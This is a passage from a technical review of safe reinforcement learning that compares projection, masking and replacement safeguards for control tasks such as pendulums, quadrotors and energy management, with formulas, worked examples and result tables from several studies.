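Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic as an alternative for the policy approach. This second critic learns the discounted sum of present and future penalties for each proposed action, and the actor is trained to keep that sum low while maximising the ordinary return. Because the sum includes later interventions, the penalty critic can draw the actor into the interior of the set. For A2C, it has the same effect as a penalty in the environment approach.

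### The experiments

The results below come from the version that appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026. Markgraf and colleagues used four simulated tasks:

- **Pendulum:** the agent balances a pendulum upright with a single control input. A control invariant set around the upright position defines safety.
- **Quadrotor:** the agent steadies a quadrotor with two thrusts. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane, has six state dimensions and experiences random disturbances. Safety again depends on a control invariant set.
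- **Seeker:** a point-like robot accelerates towards a goal while avoiding three obstacles, at least one of which lies between the start and the goal. The verifier computes a set of safe actions at each step.
- **Energy management:** the agent controls a battery and a heat pump in a building for one day. It must keep the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 degrees, and its reward depends on electricity costs and on the distance from a set temperature.

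The team trained agents with TD3 and A2C. It tuned each algorithm's settings without a safeguard and kept them for all variants. It trained each variant seven times and tested every trained agent with ten random seeds. For each remedy, it tried the weights 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The tables show mean returns, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, they show the result for the best of the four weights, with that weight in brackets.

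| TD3 | Environment | Environment with penalty | Policy | Policy with per-sample loss | Policy with penalty critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 (0.1) | −10.5 | −8.1 (0.1) | −7.5 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 (2) | −66.3 | −49.3 (2) | −44.3 (2) |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 (0.5) | −51.3 | −26.1 (0.5) | −31.0 (0.5) |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 (0.1) | −26.5 | −13.6 (1) | −12.6 (2) |

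Without remedies, the environment approach did clearly better on three tasks, and the policy approach did slightly better on the pendulum. Several training runs of the policy approach failed to converge. These results fit the prediction that aliasing does more harm when the algorithm calculates the gradient through the projection.

Both remedies for the policy approach improved its returns on all four tasks. The penalty critic had the higher mean on the pendulum, the quadrotor and energy management, while the per-sample loss did better on the seeker task. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to where the best action lies. In the balancing tasks it is often inside the verified set, which the penalty critic can reach. In the seeker task an obstacle blocks the direct route, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary, where the simpler loss is enough. This explanation is plausible,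 but some of the differences are small. On the pendulum, the two means are 0.6 apart, and each has a standard deviation of about 6.

The penalty in the environment approach was less reliable. On the pendulum and in energy management, all four weights gave lower returns than no penalty. In energy management, weights of 1 and 2 stopped the agent from triggering the safeguard, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1 and −20.9, respectively. On the quadrotor, the penalty helped a great deal. A weight of 2 reduced the safeguard's interventions from about 194 per episode to 46.

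In statistical tests, at least one remedy for the policy approach matched or beat the penalised environment approach on every task. This comparison somewhat favours the policy approach, which had eight chances to do well (two remedies with four weights each), while the penalty had four.

For A2C, the two approaches gave identical results without remedies, as the theory predicts, so the next table needs only one column for them.

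| A2C | No remedy | Penalty or penalty critic | Per-sample loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 (0.5) | −7.1 (2) |
| Quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.3 (1) | −58.6 (0.5) |
| Seeker | −19.5 | −22.0 (0.1) | −24.8 (0.1) |
| Energy management | −14.1 | −13.4 (2) with penalty, −13.0 (0.5) with penalty critic | Unclear |

The per-sample loss worked best on the pendulum, where its returns were between −7.1 and −8.0 at every weight, while the penalty's returns ranged from −24.6 to −156.4. The penalty did better on the quadrotor. On the seeker task, every remedy made A2C worse, and plain A2C had a higher return than any TD3 variant. A penalty weight of 1 also raised the number of interventions on that task from 57 to 100 per episode, although the penalty is meant to reduce them.

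The A2C results for energy management contain two inconsistencies. All published figures for the per-sample loss match those for TD3 exactly, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. The penalty and the penalty critic also have different results, although they should be equivalent in theory. The differences in return are less than 1 point, but this row is weak evidence for any ranking.

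The policy approach also needs much more computation because it differentiates through the projection. With TD3, it took about 3.6 times as long as the environment approach on the seeker task, 5 to 6 times as long on the pendulum, and 9 to 13 times as long on the quadrotor and in energy management. The seeker task needed the least computation because its safeguard only checks whether an action lies in a given set, while those for the other three tasks check whether one zonotope contains another. On the quadrotor, the penalised environment approach achieved about the same return as the penalty critic in a ninth of the time.

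## Action masking

With action masking, the agent chooses only from verified actions, so the induction proof applies and no proposed action needs correcting. But the verifier has to supply a large part of the verified set at every step. Krasowski and colleagues note that if the verifier can efficiently confirm only one or a few actions, the agent can't explore enough alternatives to find the best one.

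### Discrete actions

For a list of actions, the mask sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b π(b | s), where b runs over A_φ(s).

Suppose the car's pedal has only four positions and the safety function again accepts everything up to 0.2:

| Pedal position | −1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
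| Policy's probability | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Verified | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probability after masking | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |

The verified actions have a total probability of 0.6, so the mask divides each by 0.6. Their ratios stay the same.

The policy network gives each action a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Programmers usually apply the mask by replacing the scores of rejected actions with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. If a rounding error makes the verifier reject every action, all scores become equal and the softmax gives every unsafe action the same probability. The program has to catch this case and call a failsafe controller.

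### Policy gradients under a mask

Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the usual policy gradient still applies under masking, even though the mask comes from outside the policy network. In any given state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is differentiable too, and the policy gradient theorem holds for it.

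If the agent in the example chooses 0.2 and receives a return of 1, the gradient for the four scores is (−0.1, −0.2, 0.7, −0.4) without a mask and (−0.17, −0.33, 0.5, 0) with one. With the mask, the score for 0.8 gets no direct update, so the agent doesn't learn from this state that 0.8 is unsafe.

Huang and Ontañón tested masking with PPO in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game where the agent had to harvest resources. On larger maps, a larger share of the possible commands is invalid. A random choice of the unit to command is valid one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map. They compared masking with a penalty for invalid commands. The table shows results for a penalty of 0.01, which did at least as well as the other penalty sizes on every map. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

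| Map | Return with penalty | Return with mask | Training needed with mask | Training needed with naive mask | Return after removing the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 9% | 12% | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 11% | 14% | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 11% | 31% | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 18% | 49% | 17.4 |

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1 percent of the training time on every map, while penalised agents needed between 0.4 and 3.4 percent. Naive masking samples actions from the masked probabilities but calculates the gradient from the unmasked ones. Agents trained this way mostly solved the task, but their policies changed far more between updates and they learned more slowly on large maps.

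The last column shows that the mask has to stay in place after training. On the largest map, agents whose mask was removed chose about 150 invalid actions per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps.

These results concern learning speed rather than safety, because an invalid command wastes a turn but does no damage. The mask covered only two of the eight parts of a command, so some invalid commands still got through. Each result is also an average of only four training runs.

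### Q-learning under a mask

A masked DQN agent explores by drawing uniformly from the verified actions, and otherwise takes the verified action with the highest Q-value. The learning target must change as well. Krasowski and colleagues restrict its maximum to the actions verified in the next state:

target = r(s, a) + γ max over a′ in A_φ(s′) of Q(s′, a′).

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the four pedal positions have Q-values of 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the next state, where the safety function again rejects position 0.8. The ordinary target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, while the masked target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The ordinary target relies on an action that the agent can never execute there, so no experience would correct an inflated value of 5. Because DQN learns from stored experience, the program should store the next state's verified set with each record or be able to recompute it.

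With discrete masking, the agent always executes the action it proposes. The naive and safe action tuples are therefore identical, and PPO avoids the mismatch that replacement can cause.

### The cost of checking every action

Like random replacement, a discrete mask requires testing every action in the current state, so computation time grows in proportion to the number of actions. Checking four pedal positions is quick, but a robot arm with six joints and five settings per joint has 5⁶ = 15,625 actions. At a tenth of a millisecond per check, one mask would take about 1.6 seconds.

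Designers can do this work before training if the state space is small. For example, the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calculates the risk of every state-action pair in advance and only looks up the mask during training.

Researchers can also split an action into parts and mask each part separately. On the 24×24 map, μRTS has about 3 billion possible commands, but Huang and Ontañón's network needs only 1,188 scores because it scores each part of a command independently. But separate masks can't express a rule that links the parts. If a car may turn sharply or drive fast but not both, the masks must forbid one of the two completely.

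### Rescaling a box

A continuous mask can't list the verified actions, so it has to describe them as a set. Krasowski and colleagues proposed a simple version, which they tested on a pendulum and a quadrotor. It requires the action space and the verified set to be boxes with sides parallel to the axes and the same centre. In each dimension, the mask stretches or shrinks the first box to fit the second:

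ã = min A_φ + (a − min A) × (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A).

In the running example, A = [−1, 1] is centred at 0. The largest interval centred at 0 that fits inside the verified set [−1, 0.2] is [−0.2, 0.2], which covers only one third of that set. A proposed action of 0.8 becomes −0.2 + 1.8 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.16.

The agent can no longer brake harder than −0.2, although full braking is verified. If the vehicle ahead slowed down and the verified set shrank to [−1, −0.5], no interval around 0 would fit inside it. The induction proof guarantees that a verified action exists, but the agent couldn't select it under this mask. The designer would need a failsafe controller, or a stricter safety function that accepts an action only if a box centred on 0 fits inside the verified set in every possible next state.

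The mask transforms every action the agent proposes unless the whole action space is verified as safe. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise recording the agent's original proposal, because recording the transformed action would make learning inconsistent.

### Masks for general convex sets

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended continuous masking to convex sets with other shapes and centres. Their "relevant" actions can be the verified safe ones or any others worth trying. In their quadrotor tasks, an optimiser computes the set at each step as a zonotope with fixed generator directions. It scales the generators to make the zonotope as large as possible while keeping all reachable next states inside a control invariant set.

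**The ray mask** pulls each proposal towards the centre c of the verified set. It draws a ray from c through the proposal and measures the distance along this ray to the edge of the verified set, λ_φ, and to the edge of the action space, λ_A. It then executes

ã = c + (λ_φ / λ_A)(a − c).

In the running example, c is −0.4. The verified set ends 0.6 above c and the action space ends 1.4 above it, so the mask maps 0.8 to −0.4 + (0.6 / 1.4) × 1.2 ≈ 0.11. The mask also moves verified proposals. For the drone above the triangular yard, if c = (−0.5, −0.5), the mask moves the rejected proposal (1, −0.5) to (0.36, −0.5) and the verified proposal (0.5, −0.5) to (0.07, −0.5).

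Different proposals within the action space always lead to different executed actions, so there is no action aliasing. The distortion caused by the map from proposed to executed actions doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient for PPO is ∇ log π(a | s) times the advantage of the executed action. PPO therefore works the same way whether the mask belongs to the policy or the environment.

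**The generator mask** uses the definition of a zonotope. The agent chooses a vector β with entries between −1 and 1, and the mask maps it to the action c + Gβ. In the running example, c = −0.4 and G = 0.6, so β = 0.8 gives 0.08. The number of generators must be the same in every state because it determines the size of the network's output.

If the policy draws β from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the executed action has mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ. The gradient with respect to μ becomes

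Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(ã − c − Gμ).

This reduces to the usual gradient if G is square and invertible. With more generators than action dimensions, several vectors β can produce the same action, so aliasing occurs again in a different form. A normal distribution is also unbounded, so the program must keep each entry of β between −1 and 1, for example by clipping, or the action could leave the verified set. The gradient formula does not account for such clipping.

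**The distributional mask** is the closest counterpart of the discrete mask. It sets the policy's density to zero outside the verified set and rescales the rest. To sample an action, it takes a random walk inside the set. Each step picks a direction and draws a new point from the density along that line. With N action dimensions, the walk takes N³ steps per action, which is 216 for six dimensions.

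The exact gradient has two parts:

∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z(s),

where Z(s) is the probability that an unmasked proposal would be verified. Stolz and colleagues could not differentiate Z for zonotopes, so they left out the second part. This is the continuous version of Huang and Ontañón's naive mask. With exact advantages, the omitted part would average to zero in a single step, because it is the same for every action in a state. However, critics make errors, and PPO reuses each batch while Z changes.

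The masks have different effects on the untrained agent in the running example, which draws its proposals uniformly from [−1, 1]:

| Mask | Actions within reach | Proposal of 0.8 becomes | Average executed position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear rescaling | [−0.2, 0.2] | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ray | [−1, 0.2] | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| Generator | [−1, 0.2] | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Distributional | [−1, 0.2] | Cannot occur | −0.40 |

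### Results on four tasks

Stolz and colleagues trained PPO agents with each mask, with random replacement and without a safeguard, using ten random seeds per method. In the seeker task, a point had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two tasks required stabilising a quadrotor, one in a vertical plane (2D) and one in full space (3D). In the fourth task, a simulated two-legged walker had to keep its total motor effort below a limit. The table shows mean returns after training; higher is better.

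| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted share of action space | 70% | 28% | 25% | About 8% |
| No safeguard | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Not run |

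Masking clearly beat replacement on the seeker and walker tasks, and the two were about equal on the quadrotor tasks. From the seeker and quadrotor results, Stolz and colleagues infer that masking has an advantage when the set of permitted actions isn't too small. The walker results contradict this, since that task had the smallest permitted set and the largest advantage. The limit on the walker's actions was the same in every state, which may have made masking easier.

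The seeker result probably exaggerates the gap. Replacement agents often reached the goal during training, when their choices and the substitutes were random. The final test ran their policies without randomness, and none of the ten runs that Stolz and colleagues plot reached the goal. The replacement agent's learning rate, chosen by hyperparameter search, was also about 180 times smaller than the generator mask's.

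The walker without a safeguard failed because each violation ended the episode. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, ordinary PPO earned 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05 percent of its actions would have respected the limit. The generator mask probably did worse than the ray mask because the agent had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors. The generator mask did better than the ray mask in early trials with 12 generators.

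Stolz and colleagues consider the earlier linear rescaling unsuitable for the 2D quadrotor task because the optimiser often found no solution when they restricted the set of permitted actions to a box.

### Correcting the truncated policy

The follow-up paper *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) supplies the missing part of the distributional mask's gradient. It calculates Z exactly when the verified set is a box and the policy draws each action dimension independently. For other convex sets, it approximates Z with a box inside the set, a box around it or a weighted average of the two. The agent still samples from the true set, so an error in Z affects learning but not safety.

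They also made sampling faster by drawing ordinary proposals and keeping the first verified one, switching to the random walk after 100 failures. The 2025 paper *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* relies only on repeated draws, which, as Stolz and colleagues point out, have no guaranteed time limit.

Using the mask with SAC requires the derivative of a sampled action with respect to the policy's parameters. The follow-up writes the action as μ + Lε, where L describes the spread and ε is a random draw. The derivative is only approximate because the set from which ε is drawn also shifts when μ changes.

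The team compared the old and new calculations with PPO and SAC on seeker tasks in two and three dimensions and on the 2D quadrotor. On both seeker tasks, agents using the old shortcut failed to learn. On the quadrotor, the exact calculation for boxes gave PPO its highest return, but with general convex sets the shortcut did slightly better than the approximations. The correction therefore usually helps, though a more accurate Z doesn't always improve learning. On the seeker tasks, SAC did best with the box around the set, which was often the least accurate approximation. The team suggests that overestimating Z prevents numerical problems when Z is close to zero.

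Boxes worked on the quadrotor in the follow-up, which also weakens the earlier conclusion that they are unsuitable for that system. The results may differ because the follow-up changed how it computes the sets.

The same approach could cover verified sets made of several separate pieces, such as the actions that pass an obstacle on the left and those that pass it on the right. The agent would choose a piece according to its probability and then sample an action within it. The experiments didn't test this, and the published entropy formula doesn't weight each piece by its probability. For a uniform policy over two separate intervals of length 2, the formula gives log 8 instead of the correct log 4.

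### Does masking leave exploration undisturbed?

Krasowski and colleagues argue that masking doesn't affect the exploration strategy, because it only maps exploration from the action space to the verified set. They compare it to the routine rescaling of actions. For their linear mask, the claim holds for the shape of the distribution. The mask doesn't concentrate probability on the boundary of the verified set or replace a trained agent's actions with random ones.

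The mask does change the scale of the proposal, however. With the mask [−0.2, 0.2], random variation of 0.1 in the proposal becomes 0.02 in the pedal position. The same proposal can also produce different pedal positions, since 0.8 becomes 0.16 behind another vehicle but stays 0.8 on an open road where every action is verified. The agent has to learn this difference from the state.

The ray mask also changes the shape of the action distribution. In the running example, it maps 70 percent of uniform proposals to the upper half of the verified set and 30 percent to the lower half. The effect is larger when the verified set is long and thin. If the action space is a square and the verified set is a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide, the mask maps only 5 percent of uniform proposals to the two triangles at the rectangle's short ends, which make up half its area.

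*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) addresses this crowding. The agent chooses a target for a motion planner, and the mask turns each ray before scaling it. In two dimensions, the mask matches the share of proposals in each direction to the share of the set's area there. In higher dimensions, it uses ellipsoids that approximate the two sets. The map is still reversible, so there is no aliasing. Richter and colleagues report faster learning and better performance than competing methods in simulated robot table tennis. The map guarantees a feasible plan only for the current step. Safety at later steps depends on a control invariant terminal set in the planner.

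How smoothly a mask changes actions may matter more than whether it changes all of them. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two versions of the ray mask, one that left safe proposed actions unchanged and one that moved all proposed actions continuously. On a pendulum, the continuous version learned faster and produced better final policies. On an energy task, it started more slowly but also ended with the better policy.

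The need to compute a set at every step is a bigger drawback because it slows training. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, seeker training took 0.045 hours without a safeguard and 0.70 hours with the generator mask. Most of the increase came from computing the set. The replacement agent also needed the set because it sampled actions from it. On the walker, the distributional mask added so much sampling time that one run would have taken about 60 hours, compared with 0.35 hours without a safeguard.

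A ray mask can work without an explicit description of the whole set. It needs one interior point and the distance to the boundary along one ray, which Richter and colleagues calculate from the planner's constraints. The set must still be convex, and an optimiser must be able to handle the constraints in time.

A simplified set also limits exploration. If the best pedal position is −0.3, a projection agent can still propose and execute it, but an agent restricted to the centred box cannot.

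## Experiments that compare the categories directly

If every safeguard that lets the agent reach the whole verified set allows the same best achievable return, only experiments can show which one helps an agent learn. The broadest direct comparison is still the one that accompanies the survey by Krasowski and colleagues. The first version, from May 2022, tested only an inverted pendulum, and the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023 added a quadrotor.

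### The two systems

The pendulum has two state dimensions, its angle θ from the upright position and its angular velocity. One motor torque a acts on it:

θ̈ = (g / l) sin θ + a / (m l²).

Here m is the mass, l the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The torque from gravity grows as the pendulum leans further from upright, so beyond some angle the motor can't bring it back. For example, suppose a pendulum has a mass of 1 kilogram, a length of 1 metre and a torque limit of 5 newton metres (round numbers chosen for illustration). The motor can hold it still at up to about 31 degrees from upright. If the pendulum swings through the upright position at 1.5 radians per second, full torque in the other direction can still catch it, but at 1.7 it falls. A control invariant set therefore has to limit the angle and the velocity together.

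The quadrotor flies in a vertical plane. Its state has six dimensions (two positions, two velocities, the tilt angle and the tilt rate), but the agent has only two control inputs. To move sideways, the quadrotor must tilt, and tilting reduces the upward part of its thrust. At a tilt of 10 degrees and constant height, it accelerates sideways at about 1.7 m/s². To stop, it has to tilt the other way, so an action that looks harmless can leave too little room to recover several steps later.

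In both tasks, the agent must stabilise the system, and an action is verified if every possible next state stays in a control invariant set. All safeguards for a task share this set, so differences between them can't come from one having a less conservative verifier. The linear mask is a partial exception because it shrinks the shared verified action set to a centred box.

### Six hundred runs per task

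Krasowski and colleagues used five algorithm settings: TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions. For each setting, they trained twelve configurations that varied the safeguard and the learning tuple, with ten random seeds per configuration, for a total of 600 training runs per task. Each run lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum (36 million in total) and 200,000 steps on the quadrotor (120 million in total).

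No agent with a safeguard violated the safety specification. The induction proof already guarantees this for the simulated model, so the result confirms that the implementation works. On average across the experiments, agents with action replacement earned the most reward, although it is the simplest of the three categories to build. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a reward penalty for engaging the safety check improved training.

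On the quadrotor, three of the algorithms without a safeguard violated safety at rates of 0.94 to 0.96 after training. They also earned the lowest rewards, because an agent that has lost control of the quadrotor can't collect much reward for holding it steady. On this task, then, using a safeguard didn't require giving up performance for safety.

### The ranking depends on the algorithm

Replacement does better on average, but not with every algorithm. The table shows deployment rewards on the quadrotor for agents trained with the naive tuple, which records the proposed action without a penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

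| Algorithm | Safeguard | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | Masking | −0.16 |
| TD3 | Random replacement | −0.19 |
| TD3 | Projection | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous | Failsafe replacement | −0.27 |
| PPO, continuous | Masking | −0.43 |

With TD3, masking did best and beat random replacement by 0.03. With continuous PPO, it came last, 0.16 behind failsafe replacement. A researcher who had tested only one of these algorithms would therefore have recommended masking or advised against it depending on which one they chose.

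The choice of algorithm affected performance more than the choice of safeguard. Switching from TD3 to PPO lowered the masked agent's performance by 0.27, three times the gap between masking and projection under TD3.

One possible explanation is that the safeguards differ in how much they help a poorly trained agent. The task is to stabilise the quadrotor, and a backup controller that keeps it inside an invariant set helps to do that. A masked agent gets no such help because it must choose every action itself. Unlike PPO, TD3 can reuse old experience, so 200,000 steps may have been enough for TD3 to learn good control inside the mask but too few for PPO. If so, longer training should narrow PPO's gap between masking and failsafe replacement.

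The paper's reward formula gives positive values, but the reported rewards are negative. The formula may lack a minus sign, or the program may have subtracted a constant. The unsafe agents' low scores suggest that values closer to zero are better, so the ranking probably stands. Ratios are less reliable, because if the program subtracted a constant, a reward of −0.16 is still 0.27 better than −0.43 but can't meaningfully be called 2.7 times as good.

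### Better masks changed the result

The poor 2023 result for masking with PPO came from one mask, the centred box. PPO agents using the more flexible masks of Stolz and colleagues later did about as well as agents using random replacement, or better. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence against using the centred box with PPO, but weak evidence against continuous masking in general.

Wang's driving study has a similar limit, because her masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

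### How large a penalty should be

Krasowski and colleagues' finding that a penalty helps has held up less well than their finding on safety. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm and colleagues (2023) tried several fixed penalties on a PPO agent with a failsafe safeguard. In their Point-Button task, a simulated robot must press the right button while avoiding obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention didn't change how often the safeguard acted. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the safeguard above all else, and its task performance fell drastically. The useful range, if there is one, lies between these two values, and a designer can't know in advance where.

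In Markgraf and colleagues' projection experiments, too, a penalty helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Designers therefore have to tune the penalty for each task, and a fair test has to include a penalty of zero.

Thumm and colleagues wanted fewer interventions because a failsafe controller can disturb people even when it keeps them safe, for example by braking abruptly. They compared the fixed penalty with constrained reinforcement learning and with two methods of their own, proactive replacement and proactive projection, which change an action before the failsafe controller has to step in.

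The ordinary check tests a *shielded trajectory*, which is one step of the agent's intended motion followed by a failsafe manoeuvre. If this trajectory is safe, the action is safe. The proactive check also tests a *verification trajectory* and changes the agent's action if that trajectory could meet an obstacle, even when the shielded trajectory is safe.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, 60 metres from a wall, and can reliably brake at 5 m/s². The ordinary check allows it to keep its speed for almost another second and then requires full braking. A check that predicted the car's position 1.5 seconds ahead would show it 30 metres from the wall and needing 40 metres to stop. This check could intervene at once, when braking at 3.3 m/s² is still enough.

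The proactive methods combined high task performance with few failsafe interventions and no safety violations in tests on Safety Gym, an older collection of simulated safety tasks, and on a task in which a robot works beside a person. Constrained reinforcement learning can also reduce interventions, but most implementations tolerate some violations, so it needs the failsafe controller to give a hard guarantee.

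These results make the intervention rate harder to use as a score. A proactive safeguard may change the agent's actions more often while the failsafe controller acts less often. That counts as more intervention if the evaluator cares about the agent's freedom, but less if the evaluator cares about sudden braking.

### Replacement and projection in energy management

The 2023 study by Ceusters and colleagues supports replacement in a very different setting. Their agents controlled a simulated system that supplies several forms of energy, with constraints known in advance. They compared two replacement methods with OptLayer, a projection method, and with an agent without a safeguard. The table shows how useful each policy was at the start of training, as a percentage of the level that the agent without a safeguard eventually reached.

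| Method | Category | Usefulness at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeFallback | Failsafe replacement | 94.6% |
| GiveSafe | Random replacement | 82.8% |
| OptLayer | Projection | 77.8% |
| No safeguard | None | 35.5% |

After training, SafeFallback reached 102.9 percent, slightly more than the agent without a safeguard. The replacement methods also avoid solving an optimisation problem at each step.

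However, the early results are weak evidence about learning, because the agents had hardly begun to learn. They mainly reflect how well the substitute actions suit the task, which matters to an operator who has to run the system from the first day. The final difference of 2.9 points is better evidence, but it is much smaller.

In both the quadrotor and the energy system, the safe substitute action also helps with the task. When safety and progress conflict, as in the seeker task with an obstacle in front of the goal, a substitute chosen without regard to the goal can hold the agent back. This may be why replacement did so much worse on the seeker task in the experiments of Stolz and colleagues.

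### Action constraints in robotics

Researchers on action-constrained reinforcement learning have run similar comparisons. Here the designer states directly which actions are permitted, for example by limiting the total power that a robot's motors may draw. As with a safety function, the agent must learn while something keeps its actions inside a given set. The guarantee is narrower because nobody has verified that the permitted actions lead only to safe states, so a robot can respect its power limit at every step and still fall over.

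In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) tested existing algorithms and new variants of them in several robotics environments with several types of constraint. They report, as one of their surprising findings, that a straightforward baseline was effective. They also published the test problems and code.

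This agrees with the success of simple replacement in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, since more complex methods did not reliably perform better in either study. It doesn't support replacement in particular, because the two benchmarks compare different sets of methods. The benchmarks are complementary because Krasowski and colleagues covered all three categories on two stabilisation tasks with one invariant set each, while Kasaura and colleagues varied the tasks and the shape of the constraints.

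### Training with the filter, and flying with it

Most of these results come from simulation, but Bejarano and colleagues also flew their agents on a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. They used only projection, so their study doesn't rank the categories. They compared agents trained with the safety filter to agents that had the filter added only after training. They also tested three changes to training: executing the filtered action, penalising corrections, and starting each episode from a state that the filter considers safe.

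Training with the filter improved performance because the agent could learn to account for the corrections. It also addressed chattering, the oscillation that repeated corrections can cause. Chattering may reduce reward only slightly in a simulator, but on a real machine it wears out parts and can excite vibrations that are not modeled.

Krasowski and colleagues trained every safeguarded agent with its safeguard, but their naive projection agents had no penalty to counter action aliasing. Such a penalty later helped Markgraf and colleagues' TD3 agents on a quadrotor. The −0.25 for projection with TD3 is therefore a result for the simplest form of projection, and a tuned version could probably do better.

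## Test tasks and benchmark suites

Krasowski and colleagues chose the pendulum and the quadrotor for their comparison because earlier papers had often used them. Their survey lists the tasks used to test the 21 general-purpose methods, including their own. The table shows how many methods in each category used each task. In the cart-pole task, a cart moves along a track to balance a hinged pole. In adaptive cruise control, a car keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

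| Task | Replacement | Projection | Masking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadrotor, 3D | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, 2D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadrotor, 1D (height only) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Grid world | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mobile robot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Linear system with two states | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

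A few other tasks, such as highway driving, occur only once. The 21 methods form 210 pairs, and only 29 of these pairs share a task, even when tasks are matched by name alone. The pendulum and cruise control are the only tasks in the table that occur in all three categories.

Tasks with the same name can also differ a great deal. No two of the four cruise control papers used the same kind of task. One used discrete states and actions, one used continuous states and actions, and two used continuous states with discrete actions. Of the last two, one used a deterministic model and the other a stochastic one. For the pendulum task, Krasowski and colleagues took the observation and reward from OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of learning tasks, but allowed actions up to 30, whereas Gym's limit is 2.

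### Models, simulators and hardware

Seven of the 21 methods were tested only on deterministic models, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. Twelve were tested only on stochastic models. The survey's own method was tested on one of each, and the entry for Huang and Ontañón's grid world doesn't give the model type. An experiment without disturbances can't test whether a verifier accounts for them correctly. Random disturbances need a known bound, which the survey's quadrotor task provides. Krasowski and colleagues write that they added disturbances to both of their tasks, but their pendulum equation contains none and their table lists the pendulum as deterministic.

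The test tasks in the wider set of 47 papers are more realistic. Eighteen papers cover autonomous driving, eleven aerial vehicles, eight standard control problems, six power systems, three robot arms and three grid worlds, with some papers in more than one group. Twenty-seven used high-fidelity simulators, including all six on power systems. Six appear to include physical experiments: two with quadrotors, two with robot arms and two with cars. One of these six also used a high-fidelity simulator, so 15 papers used neither a high-fidelity simulator nor physical experiments. Three of the physical experiments tested replacement, three tested projection and none tested masking.

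Besides Wang's driving study, one application paper in the survey compares masking with another category. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) tested masking and projection on adaptive cruise control and found that masking converged slightly faster.

Krasowski and colleagues argue that results from small tasks probably carry over to real systems, because engineers often verify a complex machine using a simple model plus a disturbance term, which they can then compare with the machine's recorded behaviour. This argument is convincing for the safety check but less so for learning, because an agent that controls the full machine may have to learn about many more observations and actions than the verifier's model contains.

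The safety rules in these tasks are also limited, mostly to stabilisation or reach-avoid specifications. Traffic rules are harder because the correct action depends on more than a fixed forbidden region. For example, a car has to wait at a red light and then move off promptly but safely when it turns green.

### What a benchmark suite must provide

A shared suite of tasks could make results easier to compare. To support a hard guarantee, it needs a conformant model of the simulated system, bounded disturbances, verified starting states and a constraint that must hold at every step. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) finds that verification over several steps still lacks standard benchmarks, and attributes this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and rules about time.

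### Safety-Gymnasium

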